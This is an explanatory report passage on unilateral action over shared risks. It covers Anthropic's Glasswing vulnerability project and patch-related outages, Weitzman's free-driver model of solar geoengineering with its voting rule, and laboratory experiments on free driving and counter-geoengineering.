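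Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers cannot use it before a patch exists. The Atlantic Council pointed out that two months after the launch, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its ledger. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck reported many discrepancies in the data, though it considered AI tools valuable for finding flaws.

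### Patches that caused outages

Installing a patch can break things. The best-documented disruption came from the PHP flaws of October 2026, which were unrelated to Glasswing. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security firm Calif used AI to find the first flaw in August, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Researchers at Google-owned Wiz, also using AI, found the flaws independently weeks later.

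PHP's developers released the patches on October 21. By then, the cybersecurity agencies of the European Union and Britain had advised organisations to take systems offline, and websites across the internet had become unavailable.

Installing the patches caused trouble too. On November 17 the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network that carries classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since routine maintenance often includes installing patches.

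*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cited a source who confirmed Clayton's explanation. Matishak added that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI had found the flaw, though AI had found the flaws behind the October alert. The agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their return the next day, but the source insisted that classified national security work continued. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

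Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator also had outages that month. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Therefore, only the NSA's outage counts as evidence about the side effects of rapid patching.

A quick patch can also be incomplete. On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), one of them remained from October because the first repair had not fully worked. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at creating patches.

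Anthropic had advised network operators in May to spend less time testing patches before installing them. That gives attackers less time but makes an outage like the NSA's more likely. Each operator has to weigh the two risks for its own systems, and no AI company can do this for all of them.

### How good a test Glasswing is

Nearly everyone affected by the flaws, apart from attackers, wanted them fixed. This makes software security an easy case for a unilateral fix, so Glasswing's success would be weak evidence about how a measure that many people oppose would turn out. Even so, Anthropic could scan open-source code without anyone's permission because the code is public, and volunteers who had not agreed to the project then had to deal with the results.

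Anthropic put the cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, about 5,000 times what it pledged to Glasswing. It would receive only a small part of the benefit from any reduction in that cost, so under the theory of free riding it had little reason to pay. But it also had private reasons, since much of its own infrastructure runs on open-source software and partners would have to pay for the model once their free credit ran out. Schneier called the project a fantastic public relations move. Barrett's condition, that one actor gains more than the whole cost, may have held for the search, though not for the repairs.

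Anthropic also decided whose software to protect first. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. The choice was defensible, since flaws in their products endanger people everywhere and an open-source patch protects anyone who installs it. But organisations outside the group had no way to contest it, which raises the question of how a private actor can be accountable to people it leaves out. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

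The project also defended against a capability that Anthropic had just built. The company justified building it on the grounds that others would soon do so anyway. In June it expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. On that view, the restricted release gave defenders a head start, whose value depended on how long other developers took to catch up and how careful they were when they did. Calif's discovery suggests that the head start in finding flaws was short or had never been large. Calif used only generally available models, four months after Glasswing began, and credited its knowledge of PHP's history more than the AI.

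Mythos Preview stood out most clearly in exploiting flaws, the skill that attackers need most. This skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. But knowledge of an unrepaired flaw helps whoever acts on it first, a problem Anthropic faced again when it disclosed AI findings about cryptography in November. Epoch AI expects that if models of this class became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Much of that work would fall to the volunteers who had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

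## The free-driver model of solar geoengineering

Nearly everybody wanted the flaws that Project Glasswing found to be repaired, but countries would agree much less about how far to cool the planet, because a temperature that suits India may be too cold for Russia. The economist Martin Weitzman built a simple model of what happens when any one country can set the temperature cheaply. In that model, the country that wants the most cooling gets the amount it wants, and all the others get more cooling than they want.

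### How particles cool the planet

Aircraft or balloons would carry sulphur dioxide, or some other material, into the stratosphere. Sulphur dioxide forms tiny particles there that reflect sunlight, and blocking about 1 percent of incoming sunlight would noticeably cool the Earth. Sulphate particles from burning coal also reflect sunlight, but they last only weeks in the lower atmosphere, while particles in the stratosphere last for years. Air currents carry the stratospheric particles from the equator towards the poles, so a country that releases them cannot keep the cooling to itself.

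Solar geoengineering requires little material for a project that changes the whole climate. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) estimates that injecting 20 million tonnes of sulphur compounds every year would cool the planet by about 2 °C. Mount Pinatubo released about the same amount in 1991, according to Wagner and Weitzman's *Foreign Policy* article *Playing God* (2012). The eruption cooled the planet much less because it was a single dose, and the particles fell out of the atmosphere before the oceans had time to cool fully.

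The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* describes the method as masking the warming, which would return quickly if the injections stopped.

### From sharing costs to setting the level

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering* (1996) that the technology might turn climate diplomacy from an extremely complicated problem of regulation into a familiar one of sharing costs. An agreement on emissions has to change how billions of people heat their homes and travel, whereas putting particles in the stratosphere does not depend on anyone's behaviour or on every country taking part. Governments would only have to decide what to do, how much of it to do and who should pay.

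Barrett agreed about the cost but thought that it created a different problem. One review of the options put the cost at pennies per ton of carbon dioxide offset, and the climate economist William Nordhaus found the total so low that he treated geoengineering as free. At such prices, the main obstacle would be deciding whether to do it, because some countries might prefer a warmer world. Barrett cited estimates that Russia, China and Canada would gain from gradual warming. He asked whether other countries would have to compensate these three for cooling the planet, or whether the three might try to warm it again.

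Barrett also doubted that a country would keep a promise to use geoengineering only temporarily. If it worked well, the pressure to cut emissions would weaken. And because warming would return quickly if it stopped, a country with good reason to start would have at least as good a reason to continue.

Wagner and Weitzman called an actor in this position a free driver, by analogy with the free rider. Geoengineering is "free" only to the actor who does it, since the side effects fall on others. They wrote that India's national security adviser would be failing at the job if he did not at least consider using extra sulphur to protect the monsoon. Climate diplomacy had tried for decades to get countries to act together, but Wagner and Weitzman argued that geoengineering called for coordinating "international inaction" while governments worked out what to do.

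A country that can cool the planet by one degree can also cool it by two, but Barrett's condition for one country to act, *B*₁ > *C*, treats geoengineering as a yes-or-no choice. Schelling had listed "how much" as one of three things to settle, and Weitzman made it the central question.

### Weitzman's model

Almost everyone wants more of a public good and less of a public bad, such as pollution. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is. A country suffering from heat would welcome some cooling from solar geoengineering, but past a certain point more cooling would harm even that country.

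In the model, each nation *i* has an ideal level of geoengineering, *x*ᵢ, and the actual level for the whole world is *y*. A nation's loss depends on how far the actual level is from its ideal:

- if there is too much (*y* ≥ *x*ᵢ), its loss is λ(*y* − *x*ᵢ)
- if there is too little (*y* < *x*ᵢ), its loss is (1 − λ)(*x*ᵢ − *y*)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much worse it is to overshoot than to fall short. At λ = 0.7, a nation loses 0.7 for each unit of excess and 0.3 for each missing unit. Weitzman compares this to a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. He assumes that λ is above one half because too much geoengineering is probably riskier than too little, but concedes that some scenarios could reverse this.

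Geoengineering costs nothing in the model, and no nation can undo what another has done. Without rules, the result is then

*y* = max *x*ᵢ

or in words, the highest of all the ideals. Suppose that a nation with an ideal of 3 has already brought the level up to 3. A nation with an ideal of 10 adds 7 more. The first nation now has far too much, but all it can do is stop adding its own particles, and the second would simply replace them. Neither can do better by changing its own actions, so the outcome is stable.

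This is the formula for a single-best-effort good. Hirshleifer worried that the largest contribution to such a good would be too small, but it can also be too large when people disagree about how much of the good they want.

### When one country's choice beats doing nothing

The harm a free driver does depends on how much cooling the other nations want. For example, two worlds could each have five equal nations and λ = 0.7. In the first, the nations' ideal levels of cooling are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so one nation wants far more than the rest. In the second, they are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The free driver chooses 10 in both.

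| Total loss to the five nations | Ideals 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | Ideals 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts (*y* = 0) | 4.8 | 12 |
| The free driver acts (*y* = 10) | 23.8 | 7 |
| Best level | 4.3 (*y* = 1) | 2.5 (*y* = 7) |

If nobody acts in the first world, the nations fall short of their ideals by 16 units in total, for a loss of 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. If the free driver acts, the other four nations get 10, 9, 8 and 7 units too many, for a loss of 0.7 × 34 = 23.8, about five times as large. In the second world, doing nothing leaves the nations 40 units short in total, for a loss of 12, while the free driver's action gives them only 10 units too many in total, for a loss of 7. The second world is therefore better off with a free driver than with no geoengineering, though a level of 7 would be better still.

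A short calculation gives the dividing line. Let *a* be the average ideal of *n* equal nations and *M* the highest. The total loss is (1 − λ)*na* if nobody acts and λ*n*(*M* − *a*) if the free driver does. The second is smaller when

*a* > λ*M*

so a free driver improves on doing nothing when the average ideal is more than λ times the highest. With λ = 0.7 and a highest ideal of 10, the average has to exceed 7. It is 3.2 in the first world and 8 in the second.

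Weitzman calls geoengineering an accident waiting to happen and mentions only in a footnote that the free driver's choice might be better for the world than no geoengineering. The formula for *y* shows that the free driver cools too much. Whether it does more harm than good depends on the spread of ideals, which the model takes as given. If warming hurt nearly every country badly, their ideals would probably be high and close together, as in the second world. A country that acted early, while most others still saw little need for cooling, would be closer to the free driver in the first.

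### A vote that finds the best level

Weitzman's main result is that a voting rule can pick the level of geoengineering with the smallest total loss. A proposal to raise the level passes if at least a share λ of voters supports it, and a proposal to lower it needs only a share 1 − λ. If λ = 0.7, for example, raising the level takes 70 percent of the votes and lowering it 30 percent. He proves that a level has the smallest total loss if and only if no other level can defeat it under this rule.

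The reason is easiest to see for a small increase. Let *s* be the share of people who want more than the current level. Each of them gains 1 − λ per unit of increase, and each of the others loses λ. The increase reduces the total loss if

*s*(1 − λ) > (1 − *s*)λ

which simplifies to *s* > λ. So an increase helps the world when the share of people who want it exceeds the share of votes that it needs. The same reasoning works in reverse for a reduction.

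In the first world, four of the five nations (80 percent) would support a move from 0 to 1, so it passes, and the total loss falls from 4.8 to 4.3. Only the nations with ideals of 2, 3 and 10 (60 percent) would support a move from 1 to 2, and only one nation (20 percent) would support a move back to 0. Both moves fail, so the level stays at 1. An ordinary majority vote would have approved the move to 2, where the total loss is 4.8, the same as at 0.

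The rule also gives nations no reason to lie about what they want. If the nation with an ideal of 10 claimed an ideal of 100, it would still have only one vote for each increase, and the result would still be 1. Without the rule, a nation whose ideal really was 100 would impose 100 on everyone.

Weitzman proposed setting λ at 3/4, which treats a unit of too much geoengineering as three times as bad as a unit of too little. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Under his proposal, an international assembly would vote, with votes weighted by a measure such as population. An executive body would penalise countries that disobeyed, and a court would settle disputes. If votes were weighted by population, India and China, which have about a third of the world's people, could together block any increase and force any reduction.

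Schelling expected cost sharing to be the main remaining problem, but it disappears in Weitzman's proposal because geoengineering is so cheap that countries can vote on how much to do without first arguing about who pays. Weitzman thought this might make the free-driver problem slightly easier to solve than the problem of cutting emissions.

Weitzman admitted "I do not have a good answer" to the question of how to get countries to join. In the first world, a switch from the free driver's level to the vote's would benefit every nation except the free driver, whose loss would rise from 0 to 2.7. The agreement cannot work without that nation, so the rule depends on countries that could act alone holding back. This need for mutual restraint is what makes some collective action problems so hard.

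### How much depends on the assumptions

Weitzman called the model's assumptions heroic. The prediction that the actor who wants the most geoengineering sets the level depends on some of these assumptions, and the theorem about voting depends on more of them.

Equal slopes matter only for the theorem and the comparison of losses. The model assumes that each unit of excess harms every nation equally, as does each missing unit. Weitzman could not justify this assumption and adopted it because it gives a sharp result. But a country may want a lot of cooling because heat threatens its survival. Suppose that in the first world, the nation with an ideal of 10 loses 3 from each missing unit instead of 0.3. The vote would still settle on 1, where the total loss is now 28.6. The total loss is lowest at 10, where it is 23.8, so the free driver's choice is the best one for the world. The vote would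 spare four nations moderate harm but leave the fifth severely harmed.

The shape of the losses matters less in the two examples. If each nation's loss is instead the square of its distance from its ideal, the best level is the average of the ideals, which is 3.2 in the first world and 8 in the second. The free driver's choice still produces a larger total loss than no geoengineering in the first world (294 against 114) and a smaller one in the second (30 against 330).

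Assuming zero cost is a reasonable approximation if the price is low. In the first world, the free driver gains 0.3 from each unit it adds, so it would go all the way to 10 at any constant price below 0.3 per unit and add nothing at a higher price. The result is less extreme when each additional unit costs more than the last. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024), a review of the economic theory and experiments, describes a model of this kind by Heyen in which two countries may end up with either too little geoengineering or too much.

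A version with invented numbers shows how. Let each country choose its own contribution *g*ᵢ to the total level *y*, so as to minimise

½(*x*ᵢ − *y*)² + ½*cg*ᵢ²

where the second term is the cost of its contribution and *c* is 0.5. If the ideals are 8 and 10, both countries contribute and the total is 7.2, less than either wants, because each relies partly on the other. If the ideals are 2 and 10, only the second country acts, and it stops at about 6.7, which is more than three times what the first one wants. Free driving begins when the higher ideal is more than 1 + *c* times the lower. So the same technology, at the same price, can produce free riding among countries that roughly agree and free driving among countries that do not.

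Risk can similarly restrain a free driver. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) assigns every country an additional loss that grows with the amount of geoengineering, whatever the temperature. A country that fears side effects at home would then stop before it reached its ideal temperature.

Weitzman's prediction depends most heavily on his assumption that reversing the cooling would be too difficult. If other nations could reverse it for free, the model would have no definite outcome, because nations would keep undoing each other's changes. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) studies what happens if countermeasures are feasible.

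Countries could also stop a free driver by force or pressure, which the free-driver model leaves out. In a model by Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013), only a coalition with enough economic, military or other power can use geoengineering. The coalition tries to keep out as many countries as it can, because each new member makes it harder to agree on a temperature. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model of three countries that look ahead, in which the two that want the least cooling may accept short-term losses to form a majority and keep the free driver out. If power matters this much, a small country with a strong preference would have little chance of deciding the temperature for everyone.

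Without side payments, a country that dislikes the free driver's choice has nothing to offer in exchange for restraint. In the first world, moving from 10 to 1 would save the other four nations 22.2 and cost the free driver 2.7, so any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. Bakalova and Belaia, whose 2023 model Heyen and Tavoni review, likewise found that the countries harmed would gain enough to pay off the free drivers, even when geoengineering had a cost. But each of the four would prefer the others to pay, so each has an incentive to free ride. The free driver would also have a reason to exaggerate its ideal, since a larger threat might bring a larger payment. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested side payments in the laboratory in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (2023) and found that they helped only modestly.

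A free driver could also demand emissions cuts instead of money. In a scenario by Millard-Ball, a small island state badly affected by climate change threatens to use geoengineering, and other countries agree to cut their emissions to prevent it. Finus and Furini later found that such a threat works only if geoengineering would harm other countries enough to worry them, but not so much that nobody believes the island would go through with it.

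Finally, the model assumes that each nation knows its own ideal and gets exactly the level it chooses. Real governments would have to guess how a given amount of cooling would affect their rainfall and harvests. Manoussi and colleagues found that countries with more trust in their models of the side effects use more geoengineering. The free driver might therefore be the country most confident in its models, whether or not it needs cooling the most. Governments would also find it hard to learn from mistakes because, as Wagner and Weitzman point out, it may be impossible to show which floods or droughts a particular intervention caused.

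Later research thus treats free driving as one of several possible outcomes. *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026), the newest review of these models, examines the conditions under which countries might avoid or reduce free driving. In the models above, free driving is most likely when the technology is cheap, countries want very different amounts of geoengineering, and nobody can block or undo what the free driver does.

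### Other cheap technologies with global effects

Weitzman presented geoengineering as one example of a broader class of technologies that affect people who cannot opt out and who disagree about how much of the technology they want. Asteroid deflection falls outside this class because almost nobody wants an impact. Most software repairs also fall outside it because people seldom disagree about wanting them.

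Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model may pass both tests. Open weights help researchers and small companies but also attackers, so people disagree about how capable a model should be before its developer withholds its weights. If several developers have similar models, the one most willing to publish decides for all of them, just as the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, could raise the same problem if one country released it to wipe out a pest that its neighbours wanted to keep.

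The actor's costs are likely to be low in such cases too, and AI may make low costs more common. The assumption that others cannot reverse the act may fit these cases better than it fits geoengineering, because copies of a published model can last indefinitely, while particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years.

The assumption of equal slopes is no easier to defend outside climate policy, and side payments would be harder to arrange where the potential free drivers are thousands of private actors instead of a few governments. The voting rule also requires a single scale on which everyone's preferences can be placed and a level that can be lowered as well as raised, both of which are unusual outside climate policy. Temperature roughly provides such a scale, though countries also care about rain. Under Weitzman's rule, 30 percent of voters can reduce geoengineering that has gone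 too far, but a vote cannot recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

In the model, when a technology becomes cheap enough for more actors to use, the level of use either stays the same or rises, because without rules it is the highest ideal among those able to act. In the first world, if the nation with an ideal of 10 cannot afford geoengineering, the level is 3 and the total loss is 6.3. Once that nation can afford it, the loss rises to 23.8. In the second world, if only one nation, with an ideal of 6, could act, the total loss would fall from 12 to 3. If the nation with an ideal of 7 could act too, the loss would fall to 2.5, but each further nation able to act would increase the loss, which would reach 7 once all five could act.

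## Experiments on free driving and countermeasures

No country has deployed solar geoengineering, so economists have tested Weitzman's prediction in games that students played for money. As he predicted, the players who wanted the highest level of geoengineering mostly got it. When players could also cancel one another's efforts, the average level fell almost exactly to the level that was best for the group, but the groups earned far less.

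### A game with three ideal levels

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues had 144 students at the University of Bologna play a geoengineering game in teams of two. Teammates discussed each choice by chat and had to agree on it. The instructions never mentioned climate and called geoengineering "production". The teams played ten rounds in groups of two teams, then fifteen rounds in groups of six teams.

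Each team had an ideal level *G*\* of 2, 6 or 10, which it kept throughout. In each round it chose an effort *g* between 0 and 15. The efforts added up to the group's level *G*, and each team earned, in tokens,

150 − 4|*g*| − 10|*G* − *G*\*|

Each unit of effort cost a team 4 tokens, and each unit by which the level was above or below the team's ideal cost it 10. A team that wanted a higher level therefore gained 6 tokens from every unit it added. Each group had six teams, two for each of three ideals. In theory, the two teams with an ideal of 10 would raise the level to 10 and the others would contribute nothing, although the group as a whole would earn the most at a level of 6.

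The average level in groups of six was 9.8. The teams with an ideal of 10 supplied 86 percent of the effort, and in 37 percent of cases they split it exactly evenly. Groups earned 82 percent of the best possible total, slightly less than the predicted 87 percent.

This is good evidence that people free drive when doing so clearly benefits them. It does not show whether countries have such incentives, because the experimenters assigned the ideals and the costs. Free driving was also better for these groups than inaction. Under the payoff formula, a group in which nobody acted would have earned 75 percent of the best possible total.

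### When teams could cancel each other's efforts

After five rounds of the basic game, teams in half of the sessions could also choose negative efforts, down to −15. These represent counter-geoengineering, technical measures that cancel another actor's solar geoengineering.

Theory predicts that the two teams that want a level of 10 will each contribute 15, the two that want a level of 2 will each contribute −15, and the two in the middle will contribute 6 between them. The opposing contributions cancel, leaving a level of 6. This is the best level for the group, but the teams spend 66 units of effort to reach it when 6 would have been enough. The wasted effort should reduce total earnings to 67 percent of the maximum.

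The average level was 5.97, but earnings were only 34 percent of the best possible. The table compares average earnings per round in groups of six. The first column of results is calculated from the payoff formula, and the others show what the teams earned.

| Team's ideal level | Nobody acts | Geoengineering only | Countermeasures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
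| 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |
| **Group's share of best possible total** | 75% | 82% | 34% |

Countermeasures left every kind of team worse off, including the teams with an ideal of 2, which had the most to gain from stopping a free driver.

The level averaged 5.97 but varied widely. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4 percent of cases, zero or lower in about 23 percent, and 15 or higher in about 16 percent. Groups lost 44 percent of the best possible total to these deviations from 6 and 22 percent, less than theory predicts, to excess spending on effort.

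Abatayo and colleagues think the teams caused the swings by trying to avoid conflict. If the teams at both extremes had gone to their limits, their efforts would have cancelled out and everyone would have known what to expect. Instead, many held back, and the others had to guess by how much. Without countermeasures, a wrong guess mattered only to the teams with an ideal of 10, since the rest did best by contributing nothing. With countermeasures, all six teams had a reason to react to every surprise. For example, if the level was 0 in one round and three teams each responded by adding 6, the level would jump to 18 in the next.

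Group size made a large difference. In groups of two, where each team had only one opponent to predict, losses from misses were just 8 percent of the best possible total. The swings in groups of six shrank with practice but never disappeared.

### A second experiment, among strangers

In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They kept the three ideals and the costs but had individuals play in groups of three. The players could not communicate, and the researchers reshuffled the groups and roles in each of the 20 rounds so nobody could build a reputation. They varied how many tokens players started with, whether everyone started with the same number, how efforts combined, and whether players could use countermeasures.

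In the basic version, the average level was 10.01. But the players with an ideal of 10 contributed only 6.40 on average, or 64 percent of the total. The others supplied the rest, although they would have earned more by contributing nothing. The free-driving prediction therefore held for group totals but less well for individual contributions. A free driver can save money when others contribute by mistake, because it only has to make up the difference.

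In Wyoming, unequal starting amounts slightly lowered the average level, to 9.15. Abatayo and colleagues had suspected that inequality would make free driving worse, because the regions that warming will hurt most are also the poorest.

Under another rule, only the largest effort in the group counted, as with a single best-effort good. The players with an ideal of 10 then contributed 9.11 on average, much closer to what theory predicts, because they no longer had to guess how much the others would add. The group's level was 9.48. The other two players still contributed more than 6 units between them, and nearly all of that was wasted.

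Countermeasures had much the same effect as in Bologna. The average level was 6.06 when players started with equal amounts, and the players again spent less on fighting each other than theory predicts. Groups earned between 25 and 50 percent of the best possible total, depending on how much they started with, while theory predicted 59 to 68 percent. The Wyoming players decided alone and their levels still swung widely, which helps to rule out disagreement between teammates as the explanation for the Bologna swings. Such disagreements affected 16 percent of the Bologna groups' rounds with countermeasures and 3 percent without.

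Richer groups also ended up with more geoengineering. With countermeasures available, the average level was 3.64 when everyone started with 100 tokens and 7.75 when everyone started with 200, although theory predicts 6 in both cases.

### What the games left out

The Bologna result for groups of six comes from only six groups in each condition. Each group played 15 rounds, but rounds played by the same group are not independent evidence. The Wyoming experiment makes the main findings more credible, though its players were also students with little at stake.

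Every player knew everyone's ideal level and exactly what each level would cost. Governments would have to estimate both, which would probably make rivals harder to predict. But each round started from zero, so one bad guess could move the level by 15 units at once. Real cooling would build up over months and years, and governments could watch each other's aircraft and adjust before the temperature had moved far. The laboratory swings are therefore a poor guide to how large any real swings would be.

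The teams also could not talk to rival teams, sign treaties or impose sanctions. Ghidoni and colleagues relaxed these limits by letting teams in the game without countermeasures pay each other for restraint. When any team could make any offer to any other, the average level in groups of six was 9.5, hardly lower than without payments. Many offers were too small to be worth accepting, and teams turned down some that would have benefited both sides. When teams chose from a short list of joint offers, the average fell to 8.2. Limiting the choice of offers seems to have helped more than bargaining jointly, which suggests that negotiators would do better with a few standard deals than with complete freedom.

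### Deterrence and its conditions

A countermeasure might do its work without anyone using it. Parker, Horton and Keith, in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, imagine a state that wants to cool the planet and a rival that would lose from it. The first state moves, and the rival then decides whether to respond. The threat deters the first state under two conditions:

- once the cooling has begun, the rival does better by cancelling it than by putting up with it
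- the first state would rather have no geoengineering than geoengineering that its rival cancels

The first state can foresee the response, so it never starts. Any state able to make such a threat would in effect have a veto.

The Bologna game met only one of these conditions. Teams with an ideal of 10 had good reason to want a truce, since they earned 23 when others could use countermeasures and would have earned 50 if nobody had acted. But teams with an ideal of 2 earned 33 with countermeasures and 70 without them. Cancelling was still tempting in any single round, because each unit cost 4 tokens and could save 10. The two cases differ because Parker and colleagues give the rival the last move, whereas the free drivers in the laboratory could respond by adding more. So the threat works best when the first state cannot answer a countermeasure with more cooling.

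No technology for countering solar geoengineering exists yet. A state might release a warming agent, such as a greenhouse gas, or neutralise the cooling particles, for instance with a substance that makes them clump together and fall. Parker and colleagues think that neutralising the particles would look less hostile and leave less room for error. For the threat of either to be credible, the countermeasure would have to cost less than the harm it prevents, have tolerable side effects, and leave the atmosphere about as quickly as the particles do. Sulphur hexafluoride is a powerful warming gas, but it stays in the atmosphere for over 3,000 years, so it would keep warming the planet long after the cooling particles had gone.

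Parker and colleagues doubt that any state will develop a practical way to counter geoengineering, but *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues that countries might be able to offset moderate geoengineering in the short term, even if it meant a 25 percent fall in natural gas production.

A veto could also do harm. One state could block cooling that nearly every other country wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. If two states misjudged each other's resolve, each might keep escalating, hoping the other would give way.

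### When countermeasures lead to a treaty

Heyen and colleagues work out when the threat leads to cooperation. In their model, country A wants more cooling than country B. The countries can first agree on a treaty that either sets the level of cooling that is best for both together or bans all intervention. If they cannot agree, each acts alone, and every further unit of cooling or warming costs more than the last.

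In one example from Heyen and colleagues, country A wants 2.8 °C of cooling and country B wants 1.2 °C. Without countermeasures or a treaty, A cools the planet by about 1.9 °C, less than its ideal because of the cost, and B does nothing. If B can warm the planet at the same cost, A cools by 2.4 °C and B warms by 0.8 °C, for a net cooling of 1.6 °C. They call this a climate clash. B gets a temperature closer to its ideal but spends more than the improvement is worth, and both countries are worse off than under free driving.

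The prospect of a clash can make A willing to compromise, depending mainly on how far apart the two countries' preferred temperatures are. The table applies the model's formulas to the paper's central estimates of costs and climate damage.

| Gap between preferred temperatures | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 °C | Both cool | Both cool | Same |
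| 0.8 to 1.9 °C | Free driving | Clash | Worse |
| 1.9 to 2.0 °C | Free driving | Treaty to cool together | Better |
| 2.0 to 3.6 °C | Treaty to cool together | Treaty to cool together | Same |
| 3.6 to 5.8 °C | Treaty up to 4.0 °C, then free driving | Ban | Worse |
| Above 5.8 °C | Free driving | Ban | Better |

When the gap is small, B would rather fight than share the cost of a compromise. When it is larger, a clash is so expensive that both countries prefer a treaty. On these estimates, countermeasures help only in a narrow range around 2 °C and when the disagreement is extreme. They would help in more cases if cooling were much cheaper or climate damage much greater than the estimates assume.

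The table also depends on an assumption about bargaining. When the gap is above 3.6 °C, both countries would prefer either treaty to a clash, but A wants them to cool together and B wants a ban. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries would agree on the ban. If they agreed to cool together instead, countermeasures would improve the result for every gap above 4 °C. The case for developing countermeasures as a deterrent therefore depends partly on which treaty governments would choose, which the model does not determine.

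### Cutting emissions to restrain a free driver

Countries without a countermeasure can also restrain a free driver by making it want less cooling. *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) calls this the anti-driver incentive. In the paper's model, countries first choose how much to cut emissions and then how much geoengineering to use. The more the world cuts, the less geoengineering each country wants, including the free driver.

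The option of geoengineering also gives countries a reason to cut less, because they can rely on cooling instead. The free driver itself always cuts less. Another country cuts more if

its ideal level < λ × the free driver's ideal level

where λ is Weitzman's measure of how much worse too much geoengineering is than too little. At his suggested value of 3/4, every country that wants less than three quarters of the free driver's level would cut more. The world's total cuts rise if the average ideal is below the same line, which is also when the free driver's cooling would do more harm than good overall.

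In an example with five countries, the threat raises total cuts fivefold, enough that the free driver has no reason to use geoengineering. The other four countries do nearly all the cutting, and the free driver earns about four times as much as each of them. But this happens only if too much geoengineering is about 15 times as harmful as too little, a ratio McEvoy and colleagues consider extreme.

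They also use an index of vulnerability to climate change to estimate how much geoengineering each of five world regions would want. Africa is the most vulnerable and becomes the free driver. With λ at 3/4, the formula implies that total emissions cuts fall by about 1 percent, because the two incentives almost cancel out. An earlier laboratory experiment, however, found that the threat of geoengineering increased emissions cuts.

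This strategy would probably work less well in reality than in the model, because in the model the free driver's ideal amount of geoengineering responds immediately to emissions cuts. Real cuts take decades to have much effect on temperature, while geoengineering would act quickly. If a free driver were ready to start next year, closing power stations now would do little to change how much geoengineering it wanted.

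### Other technologies that rivals can cancel

Abatayo and colleagues argue that their results apply to anything that is good or bad depending on how much of it there is. The finding about countermeasures, however, applies only to effects that rivals can undo. Cooling may qualify, but releasing an AI model's weights does not, because nobody can recall the copies.

Where rivals can cancel an effect, the average outcome is a poor measure of how well the actors are doing. In both experiments, the average was close to the best level, yet the players lost most of what they could have earned. Missing the best level also reduced earnings far more in groups of six than in groups of two. If AI put both a technology and its countermeasure within reach of many actors, adding more actors could make the results less stable even if their preferences were balanced.

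Faster interventions could make this worse. Parker and colleagues expect that two states could negotiate for months or even years before their opposing interventions had a clear effect on the climate. A cyberattack to sabotage a rival's AI project might take effect before the two sides could negotiate.

AI could also change which side has the cheaper technology. In the model of Heyen and colleagues, a treaty to cool together is most likely when the countermeasure costs about five times as much as the cooling, and a ban when it costs about a fifth as much. A clash becomes more likely when one technology is far cheaper than the other. But as the countermeasure's cost rises without limit, country B uses less and less of it, and the clash becomes ordinary free driving again.

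## Whether one actor could really cool the planet

In Weitzman's model any country can set the temperature, and the students in Bologna and Wyoming could add cooling just by choosing a number. Real cooling would take aircraft and airbases, and other governments would have to tolerate it for decades. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether anyone could do this alone.

That year the political scientist David Victor imagined a lone "Greenfinger", a rich, self-appointed protector of the planet who pays for the cooling privately. Joshua Horton, who studies the politics of geoengineering, called unilateralism a myth in 2011 and argued that states had good reasons to cooperate. The philosopher John Halstead later agreed that people overstate the risk of unilateral action. He thought published cost estimates were too low, plausibly by a factor of ten. He also cited the legal scholar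 Edward Parson's 2014 objection that scenarios of lone action treat money as if it were the main thing a deployer needs.

### The price of a cooler planet

Weitzman used a cost of roughly $8 billion a year, which he considered small enough to leave out of his model. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner published a more detailed engineering estimate in 2018. Their hypothetical programme would start 15 years later and carry material to about 20 kilometres, aiming to halve the increase in radiative forcing, the extra energy that human emissions trap. According to Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work*, the programme would need a new type of aircraft and cost an average of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year over 15 years.

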